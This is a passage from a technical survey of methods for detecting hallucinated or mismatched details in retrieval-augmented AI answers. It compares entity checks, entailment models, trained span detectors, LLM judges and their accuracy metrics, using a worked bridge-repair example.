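A matching initial shows that two names are compatible, but not that they belong to the same person. "M. Holt" could be Maria Holt or Martin Holt. Matching surnames have the same problem. *Humanized but Still True?* counts a name as preserved if the surname survives, which is sensible for a rewrite of a single text. But if the Harlow Bridge source also quoted a councillor called Martin Holt, the invented engineer Maria Holt would pass because "Holt" is in the source. A checker should accept a surname alone only if just one person in the source has it, and should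 treat a different first name as a different person unless an alias links them.

Organisations can also share part of a name. "Denby Civil" and "Denby Civil Ltd" are probably the same company, but "Denby Group" may be its owner.

### A right number attached to the wrong thing

A checker that only checks whether a figure appears in the source would approve the claim that the council paid £4.2 million, even though the source gives that figure as the total cost of the repairs.

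Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". They asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but only one firm in the group held 256 shares. The whole group held 2,854,645.

Their benchmark has 540 questions and gives each number in an answer three separate verdicts. "Value" covers whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. "Binding" covers whether the number belongs to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope (for example, one firm or a whole group) given in the answer. "Support" covers whether the cited document is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning. The 256 shares pass on value but fail on binding and support. In another case, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash presented a debt figure from Microsoft's first-quarter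 report as the figure for the end of the fiscal year.

For the three agents tested, claims that passed the value check but failed the binding check made up 67.5% to 81.8% of all failing claims. These include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which is a different mistake from mislabelling a number. On questions about group totals, about 91% of claims passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. These shares are probably higher than in everyday use, because the questions target accounting traps and each agent could retrieve at most 30 passages. Still, the result shows that a number's presence in the source is weak evidence that the claim is correct.

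To catch errors in numbers, a checker has to record what each number measures, who or what it belongs to and which period it covers, then compare only numbers that match on all three. UnitGraph Verifier pairs quantities by the thing and the property they describe before it compares their values. It also looks for reversed comparisons, such as "higher" in the source and "lower" in the answer. Figures in US company filings are easier to pair because many carry machine-readable labels. In ordinary prose, a program usually needs a language model to work out what a number refers to.

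### Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification

A more elaborate method combines several weak tests into one score. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extract three types of mention from an answer: named entities, numbers and noun phrases. For each mention *s*, the program selects the most relevant stretch of the retrieved text, *e*, and calculates three scores:

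- **Identity** = max(*I*, *T*), where *I* is 1 if either text contains the other and 0 if not, and *T* measures how far their words overlap, from 0 to 1.
- **Semantic** = cos(embedding of *s*, embedding of *e*), which is close to 1 when the two have similar meanings.
- **Consistency** = |*N*(*s*) ∩ *N*(*e*)| / |*N*(*s*) ∪ *N*(*e*)|, where *N* is the set of numbers in a text. This is the count of shared numbers divided by the count of all distinct numbers in the two texts.

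A weighted sum gives the mention's support:

Support = *w*₁ × Identity + *w*₂ × Semantic + *w*₃ × (Consistency + *b* × *A*)

*A* is 1 if the evidence contains key terms from the user's question and 0 otherwise, and *b* is the size of that bonus. The default weights depend on the type of mention:

| Type of mention | Identity (*w*₁) | Semantic (*w*₂) | Consistency (*w*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
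| Number | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Noun phrase | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Next comes a penalty for conflicts. Simple patterns look for clashing dates, numbers or relations and set Conflict to 1 if they find any:

Margin = Support − *β* × Conflict

With the default *β* of 1, one conflict cancels out even perfect support.

The stability test is meant to expose accidental matches. The program recalculates support after each of four changes: removing the strongest piece of evidence, removing punctuation and capitals, compressing spaces, and keeping only letters and digits. The lowest result is the mention's stability. If an entity occurs several times in the answer, the program averages its two highest support scores, counts a conflict in any mention and takes the lowest stability. The entity's risk is then

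Risk = *σ*(−Margin) × (1 − *σ*(Stability)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ) and *e* is here the constant 2.718…

An entity with full, stable support and no conflict has a risk of 0.07. The risk is 0.25 if there is no support and no conflict, and 0.37 if there is a conflict and no support. The riskiest entity determines the score of the whole answer.

The consistency formula does badly on the Harlow Bridge:

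| Mention in the answer | Evidence | Shared numbers | All numbers | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 (wrong) | "14 March 2024" | 14, 2024 | 14, 2024 | 1 |
| 14 May 2024, with months as numbers | "14 March 2024" | 14, 2024 | 14, 3, 5, 2024 | 0.5 |
| 14 May 2024 (wrong) | The source's whole first sentence | 14, 2024 | 14, 2024, 4.2 million | 0.67 |
| £4.2 million (correct) | The source's whole first sentence | 4.2 million | 14, 2024, 4.2 million | 0.33 |
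| £2.8 million (correct) | "two thirds of the cost" | None | 2.8 million, and 2/3 if the program reads fractions | 0 |

Unless the program converts months to numbers, it treats the wrong date as a perfect match for the right one. The correct figure of £2.8 million scores zero because it does not appear in the source. The wrong date also scores twice as high as the correct cost when each is compared with the whole first sentence.

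The other parts of the method may not make up for this. The wrong date will also have a high identity score because two of its three words match, and none of the four changes in the stability test affects the month, so catching the error depends on the conflict patterns. Removing the strongest evidence also penalises any fact that the source gives only once, such as the contractor's name.

In their main tests, Jia and colleagues use these scores only to mark unsupported entities in example answers, which they then use to train a language model to add such marks itself. They mark an entity if its margin is below a threshold, and they tried thresholds from −0.5 to −0.1. But support runs from 0 to 1, so the margin can fall below zero only if there is a conflict. With those thresholds, Maria Holt would not be marked in the training examples, because the source contains nothing about her that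 could conflict.

Even so, the trained models beat the other detectors on average. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty answer as riskier than a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. Across three datasets, the average was 84.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 79.6% for LLaMA2-7B and 87.6% for LLaMA2-13B, which is 2.3 to 3.3 points above the best rival method. With LLaMA2-13B, leaving out the stability test lowered the score by 5.5 points, more than leaving out consistency (4.0), semantic similarity (3.5) or identity (2.4).

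Those results are for whole answers. The method was designed to check individual entities, but Jia and colleagues report entity-level AUROC for just one dataset, RAGTruth, where it was only 77% to 78%. Some of their other figures look odd. In a test with the newer Qwen3-8B, they report precision of 87.5%, recall of 81.6% and an F1 of 75.4%, but by their own definition the F1 should be 84.4%.

The paper's worked example compares two mountains, Masherbrum at 7,821 metres and Khunyang Chhish at 7,823. The answer gave both heights correctly but named Masherbrum as the taller. The trained model marked "Masherbrum" and "7821 m" as unsupported. It was right to flag the answer, but the height it marked was correct, and the error was in the word "taller".

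### Recomputing derived values

A checker can avoid false alarms on correct sums, such as the council's £2.8 million, by repeating the calculation. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Canadian bank's system does this when it checks mortgage documents against business rules. A language model writes a formula, and a calculator program does the arithmetic. A second model checks whether the formula fits the rule. If it doesn't, the first model tries again, with the rejected formula as an example of what to avoid.

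For the Harlow Bridge, the formula would be 2/3 × £4.2 million. The source contains both numbers, and its phrase "of the cost" shows that they should be multiplied.

A checker could wrongly accept a figure because some calculation happens to produce it. Suppose the answer had stated that the council paid £1.4 million. A program that tried different sums would find that subtracting two thirds of £4.2 million from the total leaves £1.4 million. The arithmetic is correct, but £1.4 million is the share the council did not pay.

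The longer the source, the more likely it is that some calculation from its numbers will match a figure in the answer by coincidence. Twenty numbers form 190 pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference, a product and two quotients, which makes 950 results. A figure rounded to two significant digits has only 90 possible digit pairs, from 10 to 99. If the checker also ignores scale, it can find a calculation that matches almost any figure.

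The model should write the formula from the claim's wording and the source, without seeing the number in the answer. It should quote the source for every input, and each input must refer to the right thing and period. A program should then do the calculation once and compare the result with the answer. If the two differ, the system should not search for another formula that fits. Keeping full precision until the end also helps, because rounding the inputs first can make a correct answer look like a mismatch.

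### Made-up figures in financial summaries

Some models make up figures so often that even a crude check would catch many of them. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the original, one trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and one trained on those examples plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 arithmetic exercises. Each version summarised the same 240 texts, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from company reports. Half of the 240 texts contained no absolute amounts.

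Li and Liu sorted the fabrications by how hard they are to detect. The table gives the share of summaries that their automatic detector flagged at each level:

| Level | Example | Original | Financial writing | Plus finance questions and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
| Covert-implicit | "maintained stable debt levels" | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

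The abstract gives 98% for overt fabrication by the third version, but the results tables give 90.8%, which matches the detailed counts (218 of 240). The paper mentions earlier findings that it has since revised, so the 98% is probably left over from a previous draft. The original model's 5.4% doesn't match its counts either, as 15 of 240 is 6.3%. Neither discrepancy changes the main result.

The trained models often repeated the same figures whatever the text was about. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the third version's summaries. One source text gave a 142% rise in Nvidia's data centre revenue but no amounts. The second version's summary of it gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion and growth of 13%. Li and Liu recommend looking for figures that recur across unrelated outputs, a quick test that doesn't require matching claims to passages.

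They also tested whether the amount of training alone was to blame. A model trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing, with no arithmetic, produced overt fabrications in 64.6% of summaries. This suggests that the cause was the added material rather than the amount. But this model often got stuck repeating a sentence, which left it less room to invent figures.

Two people labelled a sample of outputs. Where they agreed, the detector had missed 34 of 73 covert-explicit fabrications (47%). At the overt level, it missed one of 88 and raised seven false alarms, six of them on amounts that the original model had copied correctly from company reports. Most of the original model's 17.9% rate at the covert-implicit level also came from faithful paraphrases of phrases such as "remained stable".

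### Which specifics models get wrong most often

Language models seem most likely to get numbers and dates wrong. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, ran a named-entity recogniser on individual claims written by language models and calculated how often each type of entity appeared in a false one. The rates were especially high for numbers and dates, and notable for people and man-made objects. The measure is rough because it counts every entity in a false claim as an error. If a model gives the wrong date for a bridge's reopening, the bridge's name counts as an error too.

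Medical answers show a similar pattern. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) classified 59 expert-confirmed errors in answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 25 (42%) involved numeric thresholds and 14 involved the strength or logic of a recommendation. Another eight gave the wrong official grade for a recommendation (its class) or for the evidence behind it (its level). Most of the errors were near misses, such as a slightly shifted cut-off.

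The kinds of errors in numbers depend on the model and the task. The errors of Li and Liu's small models were mostly invented figures, which a search of the source can expose. The much stronger agents in *NumTrace* rarely miscopied a figure but often attached it to the wrong thing, so searching the source for the figure would miss most of their errors. Medical figures need to be compared strictly, because a small difference can matter. If a guideline sets a blood pressure threshold of 140 and the answer gives "about 135", a checker with a 5% tolerance and no rounding test would accept the answer, because the difference is under 4%.

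## Judging whether the source supports, contradicts or omits a claim

Code can compare "14 May" with "14 March", but it cannot detect that the sentence "traffic returned to the crossing in March" supports the claim that the bridge reopened in March. Judging meaning takes a language model, small or large. Detectors use such models in several ways, which differ in running cost, accuracy and whether they can show a reader the passage a verdict is based on.

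### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is a passage from the source and the hypothesis is a claim, these outcomes correspond to the claim being supported, contradicted or absent. These models are usually small (355 million parameters is a common size) and are trained on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled.

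Since the training pairs are mostly single sentences, the models do badly on long premises. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary, whose last sentence the document does not support. When a competitive model received the whole document and the whole summary at once, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Run on each pair of sentences separately, it gave these probabilities:

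| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

One good passage is enough to support a sentence, so Laban and colleagues keep the highest score in each column, and the 0.04 flags the third sentence as unsupported. They then average these three scores to get 0.67 for the whole summary. That average would be little use for finding mismatches in a longer answer. If 19 sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is still 0.93.

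Taking the highest score also means that a single accidental match can make a claim look supported. Suppose a model wrongly gives a high score to 1% of irrelevant passages. With 50 passages, an unsupported claim has a 39% chance of at least one such match if the errors are independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that learns to combine all the scores in a column. On six collections of summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, 5 points above earlier methods.

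Later systems compare claims with longer passages. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each sentence against its best-matching chunk, and averages the scores. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial detector from Deepchecks whose model can read only 512 tokens at a time. The detector discards greetings and other text with no factual content, then retrieves the most relevant chunks for each remaining claim. It gives low scores extra weight when combining them, so that many supported claims are less likely to hide an unsupported one.

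### Why many detectors have only two labels

Entailment models output probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral, but most detectors built on them use only the entailment probability. They label a claim as supported if that probability is high enough and unsupported otherwise, so claims the source contradicts get the same label as claims it omits.

Researchers sometimes group claims that the source contradicts with claims it omits. One reason is that both are errors if the answer is supposed to come only from its sources. Another is that there are few contradictions to train and test on. *MiniCheck* drops the separate label because contradictions are rare in its test data. Laban and colleagues merged the two in a collection of news summaries because most of the details that models had added were false. Researchers often merge the two even after people have labelled them separately.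 Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, had annotators mark sentences as "Contradicted" or "Not Mentioned", then counted both as unfaithful.

Merging contradictions and omissions into one label is reasonable for measuring how often a system makes errors. But it would be more useful to tell a reader of the Harlow Bridge answer that the source gives 14 March as the reopening date and that it does not mention Maria Holt. A detector with only two labels can't make this distinction, but a system could use one to flag claims and then have a larger model sort them into contradictions and omissions.

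### Small models trained for the task

Ordinary entailment data contains few claims that depend on several sentences at once. *MiniCheck* addressed this in 2024 with artificial training examples, written mostly by GPT-4. The method is easiest to see with a claim from the Harlow Bridge answer, that the council paid £2.8 million:

1. GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only in combination, such as "The repairs cost £4.2 million" and "The council paid two thirds of the cost".
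2. It writes a document that contains both. This document and the claim form a supported example.
3. It writes another document that leaves out one of the two sentences. If GPT-4 confirms that the claim no longer follows, this document and the same claim form an unsupported example.

Both examples have the same topic and claim, so a model has to check whether all the evidence is there. A second procedure starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises part of a document in one sentence, then a program deletes the sentences of that part one at a time, producing a new example with each deletion. *MiniCheck* combined the 14,000 examples from these two procedures with 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment collection. In the artificial unsupported examples, the document always lacks evidence for the claim rather than contradicting it, so the model learns about contradictions mainly from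 the existing collection.

The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters. It takes a document and a claim and returns a score from 0 to 1, and a claim passes if it scores above 0.5 for at least one document. On a test that combined ten datasets, its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. MiniCheck does not show which part of a claim is wrong unless another program has split the claim first.

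*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) checks the answer token by token instead of splitting it into claims. Its model takes the source text, question and answer as one sequence of up to 4,096 tokens. The model is an encoder, which reads the whole sequence at once and doesn't generate text. For each token of the answer, it outputs the probability that the source does not support that token. A program then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a span. In the Harlow Bridge answer, the ideal output would be two spans, "14 May 2024" and "Maria Holt", with no need to convert claims back into positions.

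Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 AI answers in which people marked the exact words at fault. In one example, the source says the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the answer says "highest 75%". The annotators marked just those two words. They also recorded whether each error was a conflict or an addition, but Kovács and Recski ignored this in training, so LettuceDetect also has two labels. The larger version, with 396 million parameters, had an F1 of 79% at recognising faulty answers and 59% at marking the faulty characters. It handles 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor, but it returns no passage to show why it marked a span.

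Other trained detectors reason in text before they mark anything. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it according to how well its spans overlapped with the annotators'. When it did badly, a larger model criticised its reasoning and asked a guiding question without revealing the right spans. The table shows how well several models marked faulty characters on RAGTruth:

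| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO (4 billion parameters) | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% |
| o3, prompted | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9% |

SOPO and LettuceDetect had an advantage because they were trained on RAGTruth examples and so learned where its annotators start and end a span. GPT-5 and o3 are also OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models now outperform them. GPT-5 found the most errors but marked far more text than the annotators did, and some of its apparent false alarms may be errors the annotators missed.

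### Large language models as judges

The simplest detector to set up is a prompt that gives a large language model the source text and either a claim or the whole answer, then asks whether the source supports it. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge*, a tool for testing RAG systems, works on whole answers. It returns "yes" or "no" with an explanation that lists the unsupported statements and quotes the source. A program should confirm that these quotations are genuine, as it should with quotations from the answer.

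Chen and colleagues found that a judge given a plain prompt was competitive with specialised detectors, contrary to some earlier reports. Their test answers drew on long sources, averaging 9,300 characters with a maximum of 94,000.

A yes-or-no verdict does not show how close the decision was. Many systems therefore use the probabilities that the judge assigned to the two words:

support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

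*Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express each verdict before it applies the formula. The operator needs access to token probabilities, but some model providers don't offer them or provide them only for the 20 most likely tokens. People can use the result to rank claims and check the most doubtful ones first.

A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the source supports the claim only if the score is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines calibration to mean that, of the predictions made with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. The formula doesn't ensure this, because P(Yes) is the probability that "Yes" comes next in the text, and nobody has fitted it to how often such claims turn out to be supported. The division also leaves out any probability that the model gave to other words. If "Yes" has a probability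 of 0.54, "No" has 0.06 and words such as "Partly" share the remaining 0.40, the score is still 0.9.

Mulakkayala and colleagues, who explicitly warn that their score is not calibrated, published counts that show the problem. They compared the scores of 6,921 claims with RAGTruth's human annotations:

| Support score | Claims | Claims that overlap a marked error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 2,050 | 952 (46%) |
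| 0.10 to 0.90 | 1,265 | 146 (12%) |
| Above 0.90 | 3,606 | 108 (3%) |

If the scores were calibrated, over 90% of the claims in the first row would be unsupported, but only 46% were. Missing annotations and the rule-based splitting may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Scores above 0.90 were much more trustworthy. The scores ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.881. Most scores are extreme, with fewer than one claim in five between 0.10 and 0.90, so a low score does not necessarily mean the case is clear-cut.

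The confidence a judge states, in words or as a percentage, is a different quantity from its token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Both need checking against labelled examples before anyone shows them to readers as probabilities.

### Measuring what happens without the source

Some detectors measure how much the source affects the probability of the model writing a sentence, rather than whether the source supports it. Removing a passage should make the name "Denby Civil" much less likely if the model had to get it from that passage, but should change little if the model could have written it anyway.

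Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tests this on individual sentences. A model processes the finished answer twice, with and without the source text, and a program compares the probabilities of its tokens:

gap = average over the sentence's tokens of [log *p*(token with source) − log *p*(token without source)]

Each probability also depends on the question and the answer so far. Suppose the average log-probability of the tokens in a sentence about the contractor is −0.5 with the source and −2.5 without it. The gap is 2, so the source made each token about seven times as likely on average (*e*² ≈ 7.4). A sentence about Maria Holt might have averages of −2.1 and −2.3, a gap of only 0.2. The detector flags sentences with small gaps.

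The scoring model can be different from the model that wrote the answer, as it was in all of Bouke's tests. An operator can therefore use a small open model to check answers from a hosted one. On RAGTruth, the AUROC for ranking sentences was 0.717 with a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters and 0.745 with one of 14 billion. MiniCheck reached 0.831 when it read the whole source, and a 14-billion-parameter judge reached 0.853.

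The method can also suggest which part of the source a sentence came from. It removes one chunk at a time and picks the chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three people checked 120 supported sentences and found that the chosen chunk fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%.

However, an answer's dependence on the source is an imperfect sign of support. A model can often answer a short factual question from memory, so removing the source may barely change the likelihood of a correct, well-supported answer. On a collection of short answers, Bouke's AUROC fell to 0.603, not far above guessing. The chunk-by-chunk version can miss support when evidence is repeated, because removing one copy leaves the other. An invented detail about the source's subject can also become more likely just because the subject is in the prompt.

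A wrong month in an otherwise correct sentence seems especially easy to miss. In the first sentence of the Harlow Bridge answer, the cost and the contractor depend heavily on the source, so they would keep the average gap high. However, a version of the method with extra features ranked contradictions about as well as invented additions (0.777 and 0.770), though not all of those contradictions were one-word changes.

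Other detectors rely on the generating model's uncertainty. The simplest ones flag sentences to which the model gave a low probability, but an invented sentence can be as fluent as a true one, and this approach scored only 0.657 in Bouke's main test. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the question several more times and looks for disagreement, so it misses any error that the model makes consistently. When Yu and colleagues adapted it to RAG answers, generating ten new answers each time, it caught only 14% and 17% of the faulty answers in two tests. Some other methods inspect the model's attention or internal activations, which requires access to its weights.

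### RT4CHART, step by step

RT4CHART, the method that Yu and colleagues developed, uses a large language model as a judge but gives it the source in pieces first. Their invented policy on free trials has four sentences, paraphrased here:

1. Only free trials can be extended, not paid plans.
2. Only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Users who qualify can ask for one extension of seven days.

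RT4CHART splits the answer into five claims, which appear in the table below. It then divides the policy into overlapping sections. In the example, each section has two sentences and shares one with its neighbour, while in real use a section has 25 sentences and shares ten. The overlap makes it less likely that a boundary will separate two sentences that belong together. The judge compares every claim with every section and picks one of the three labels:

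| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Combined | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Absent | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
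| Verified new users can extend the trial once by seven days | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A fixed rule combines the verdicts in each row into one label. The label is "contradicted" if any section contradicts the claim, "supported" if at least one section supports it and none contradicts it, and "absent" if no section does either.

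The combined label is provisional because a section can mislead when read alone. For example, it may state a rule that has an exception in a later section. The chance of a wrong label also grows with the number of sections. If the judge wrongly reported a contradiction in 1% of sections, a correct claim checked against six sections would have about a 6% chance of being labelled contradicted.

The judge therefore reads the whole source for each claim. If the provisional label is supported or contradicted, the prompt identifies the section that led to it, and the judge decides whether the surrounding text changes that section's meaning. If the label is absent, the judge searches the source without a hint. This search lets RT4CHART correct the absent label on the claim about the extension, because the evidence is in sentences 1, 2 and 4, and no section contains all three. The claim about email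 support keeps its absent label because the policy doesn't mention email support.

The judge must also go back to the whole source to extract its evidence. RT4CHART returns the supporting text for a supported claim, the conflicting text for a contradicted claim, and nothing for a claim the source omits. It flags the whole answer if it finds even one mismatch.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o mini as the judge on two sets of RAGTruth answers with corrected labels. RAGTruth++ has 408 answers, and their own RAGTruth-Enhance has 2,675. The scores are for recognising faulty answers:

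| Test set | Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ | Full method | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 |
| RAGTruth++ | No second reading | 0.851 | 0.655 | 0.740 |
| RAGTruth++ | One prompt, with no splitting or sections | 0.861 | 0.630 | 0.727 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | Full method | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| RAGTruth-Enhance | No second reading | 0.811 | 0.881 | 0.845 |

The second reading raised recall on both sets, but on RAGTruth-Enhance it produced enough extra false alarms to cancel the benefit. It still raised F1 for detecting absent claims on that set by 0.205. Splitting the answer and reading the source in sections made the largest difference to locating errors, as the earlier comparison with a single prompt showed. That comparison removed both stages at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

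RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.404 on RAGTruth++ and 0.475 on RAGTruth-Enhance for marking faulty characters, compared with 0.235 and 0.419 for LettuceDetect. On RAGTruth-Enhance, 73% of the characters LettuceDetect marked were faulty, compared with 40% for RT4CHART, but LettuceDetect found only 29% of the faulty text, compared with 59%. RT4CHART tends to mark whole sentences, which probably explains much of this difference.

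The method is weaker at recognising contradictions. It identified 41% of the answers that contained one, and 63% of the answers it labelled as contradictory actually were. When it correctly identified a contradiction, the passages it returned as evidence overlapped only moderately with those the annotators had chosen, with an F1 of 0.548. A single prompt to the same model scored 0.357. So a reader who gets a contradiction warning will often see the right passage, but not reliably.

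RT4CHART also misses changes in certainty, such as an answer that turns "may" into "will", and can flag correct answers when the source repeats or contradicts itself. With GLM-4.7, a stronger model, as the judge, recall rose to at least 98% on both sets, but precision on RAGTruth-Enhance fell from 78% to 66%. About a third of the flagged answers therefore had nothing wrong with them, up from about a fifth. That increase matters for a product that shows warnings to readers, although Yu and colleagues regard the method as robust to a change of judge.

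### Cost, delay and access

The published costs and speeds come from different tests and years, so only large differences between them mean much:

| Detector | Cost or speed | Access needed | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | $0.20 for 13,000 claims | A small downloadable model | A score |
| MiniCheck | $0.24 for the same claims | A small downloadable model | A score for each document |
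| LettuceDetect | 30–60 answers a second | A small downloadable model | Faulty spans, without evidence |
| GPT-4 as judge (2024) | $107 for the same 13,000 claims | A hosted model, plus token probabilities for a P(Yes) score | A verdict and, if asked, reasons and quotations |
| RT4CHART | About 1 cent an answer | A hosted or open model | A label, a sentence and quoted evidence for each claim |
| Context removal | Two passes over the answer | A model that can score text it didn't write | A score and, with extra passes, a likely source passage |

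Bouke estimates that context removal with the smallest scoring model needs about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. But MiniCheck needs less than twice as much computation as context removal and is considerably more accurate, so context removal makes most sense when no trained detector suits the language or subject.

Delay matters if the check has to finish before the reader sees the answer. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) timed several detectors on answers to legal questions, some of which GPT-4o had subtly altered. A single prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 5.2 seconds per answer and scored an F1 of 0.73. A chain of three prompts to the same model, which listed the claims in the source and the answer and then compared them, took 26.1 seconds and scored 0.80. A single prompt to GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds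 and scored 0.77, so switching models achieved more than half of the chain's improvement and also reduced the delay. Today's models have different speeds, but each prompt that has to wait for another still adds to the delay.

RT4CHART requires far more judgements. It splits a source of 100 sentences into six sections, so an answer with ten claims needs 60 judgements on sections and ten on the whole source. A system can run many of these at the same time, but it has to judge a claim against the sections before judging it against the whole source. Yu and colleagues present the method as a tool for audits after an operator changes a prompt or model, which seems the right use for it.

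For live answers, a sensible arrangement is to run a small detector on every claim and send the doubtful ones to a large model, which can distinguish claims the source contradicts from those it omits and quote the evidence. Bouke suggests testing a similar arrangement. The large model can't catch errors that the small detector misses, so the small detector should err on the side of flagging too many claims.

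### Proving a contradiction and proving an absence

A detector can establish a contradiction from a single passage. The sentence "The Harlow Bridge reopened on 14 March 2024" is enough to contradict an answer that gives the date as 14 May. But the detector must check the whole source before labeling the claim that Maria Holt led the repairs as absent, because any unchecked passage might mention who led them.

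A detector labels a claim "absent" when its search finds no evidence either way, so this label is very sensitive to a poor search. Suppose an answer engine produces 1,000 claims, of which the source supports 900, contradicts 40 and omits 60. The detector judges every passage it finds perfectly, but its search misses the evidence for 5% of the supported claims. It then labels 45 supported claims absent, along with the 60 that are, so about 43% of its "absent" warnings are false alarms. The same search failure can't create a false contradiction, because a contradiction requires a passage that conflicts with the claim.

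Length limits have the same effect as a failed search. LettuceDetect processes at most 4,096 tokens, and Bouke cut sources to 1,800, which shortened about a quarter of the sources in the collection of short answers. If the supporting passage was cut, the detector has no basis for the label "absent". RT4CHART's second reading is partly a safeguard against this, since it labels a claim absent only after the judge has received the whole source.

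A passage contradicts a claim only if both are about the same thing. If the source also mentioned that the bridge reopened on 3 June 2011 after earlier repairs, that sentence would seem to contradict even the correct date. A detector that finds a possible contradiction in one passage should therefore check the neighbouring text before reporting it. Some contradictions can be found only by combining two passages. To catch the error in the claim that the council paid £4.2 million, a detector needs both the total cost and the council's share.

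The system can also show the reader different evidence for each label. If a source contradicts a claim, the system can display the conflicting passage so the reader can verify the contradiction in seconds. If the claim is absent, there is no passage to quote, so it is most useful to display how much the system searched. If the detector checked every retrieved passage, "not found in the retrieved documents" is accurate. If it checked only the three passages closest to the claim, the system should either say "not found in the three passages checked" or search the rest before warning the reader.

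## How accurate detectors are and how far to trust the tests

Researchers test a detector on answers with known mismatches, which either people have marked or a program has planted. Another program then compares the detector's warnings with those mismatches, and the score depends on what that program checks. If it only checks whether each answer was flagged, a detector that flags the Harlow Bridge answer gets full credit even if it marked the correct cost as wrong and missed the mismatched date.

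### F1 for answers and for characters

The F1 scores in the previous sections combine precision and recall by this formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average of the two is 55%.

F1 can be calculated over whole answers or over characters, and the character version is called span-level F1. Dong and colleagues define its precision as the share of the detector's marked characters that the annotators also marked, and its recall as the share of the annotators' marked characters that the detector also marked.

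Suppose the Harlow Bridge answer didn't mention Maria Holt and began "The bridge reopened on 14 May 2024 after £4.2 million of repairs by Denby Civil." The annotators mark the date, which has eleven characters. Four detectors could all flag this answer and get very different span scores:

| Text the detector marks | Precision | Recall | Span-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 May 2024" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
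| "reopened on 14 May 2024" | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| "May" | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| The whole sentence (80 characters) | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The third detector arguably located the error most precisely. If the annotators had marked only "May", it would have scored 1.00 and the first detector 0.43. So a span score partly measures whether the detector and the annotators start and end their spans in the same place.

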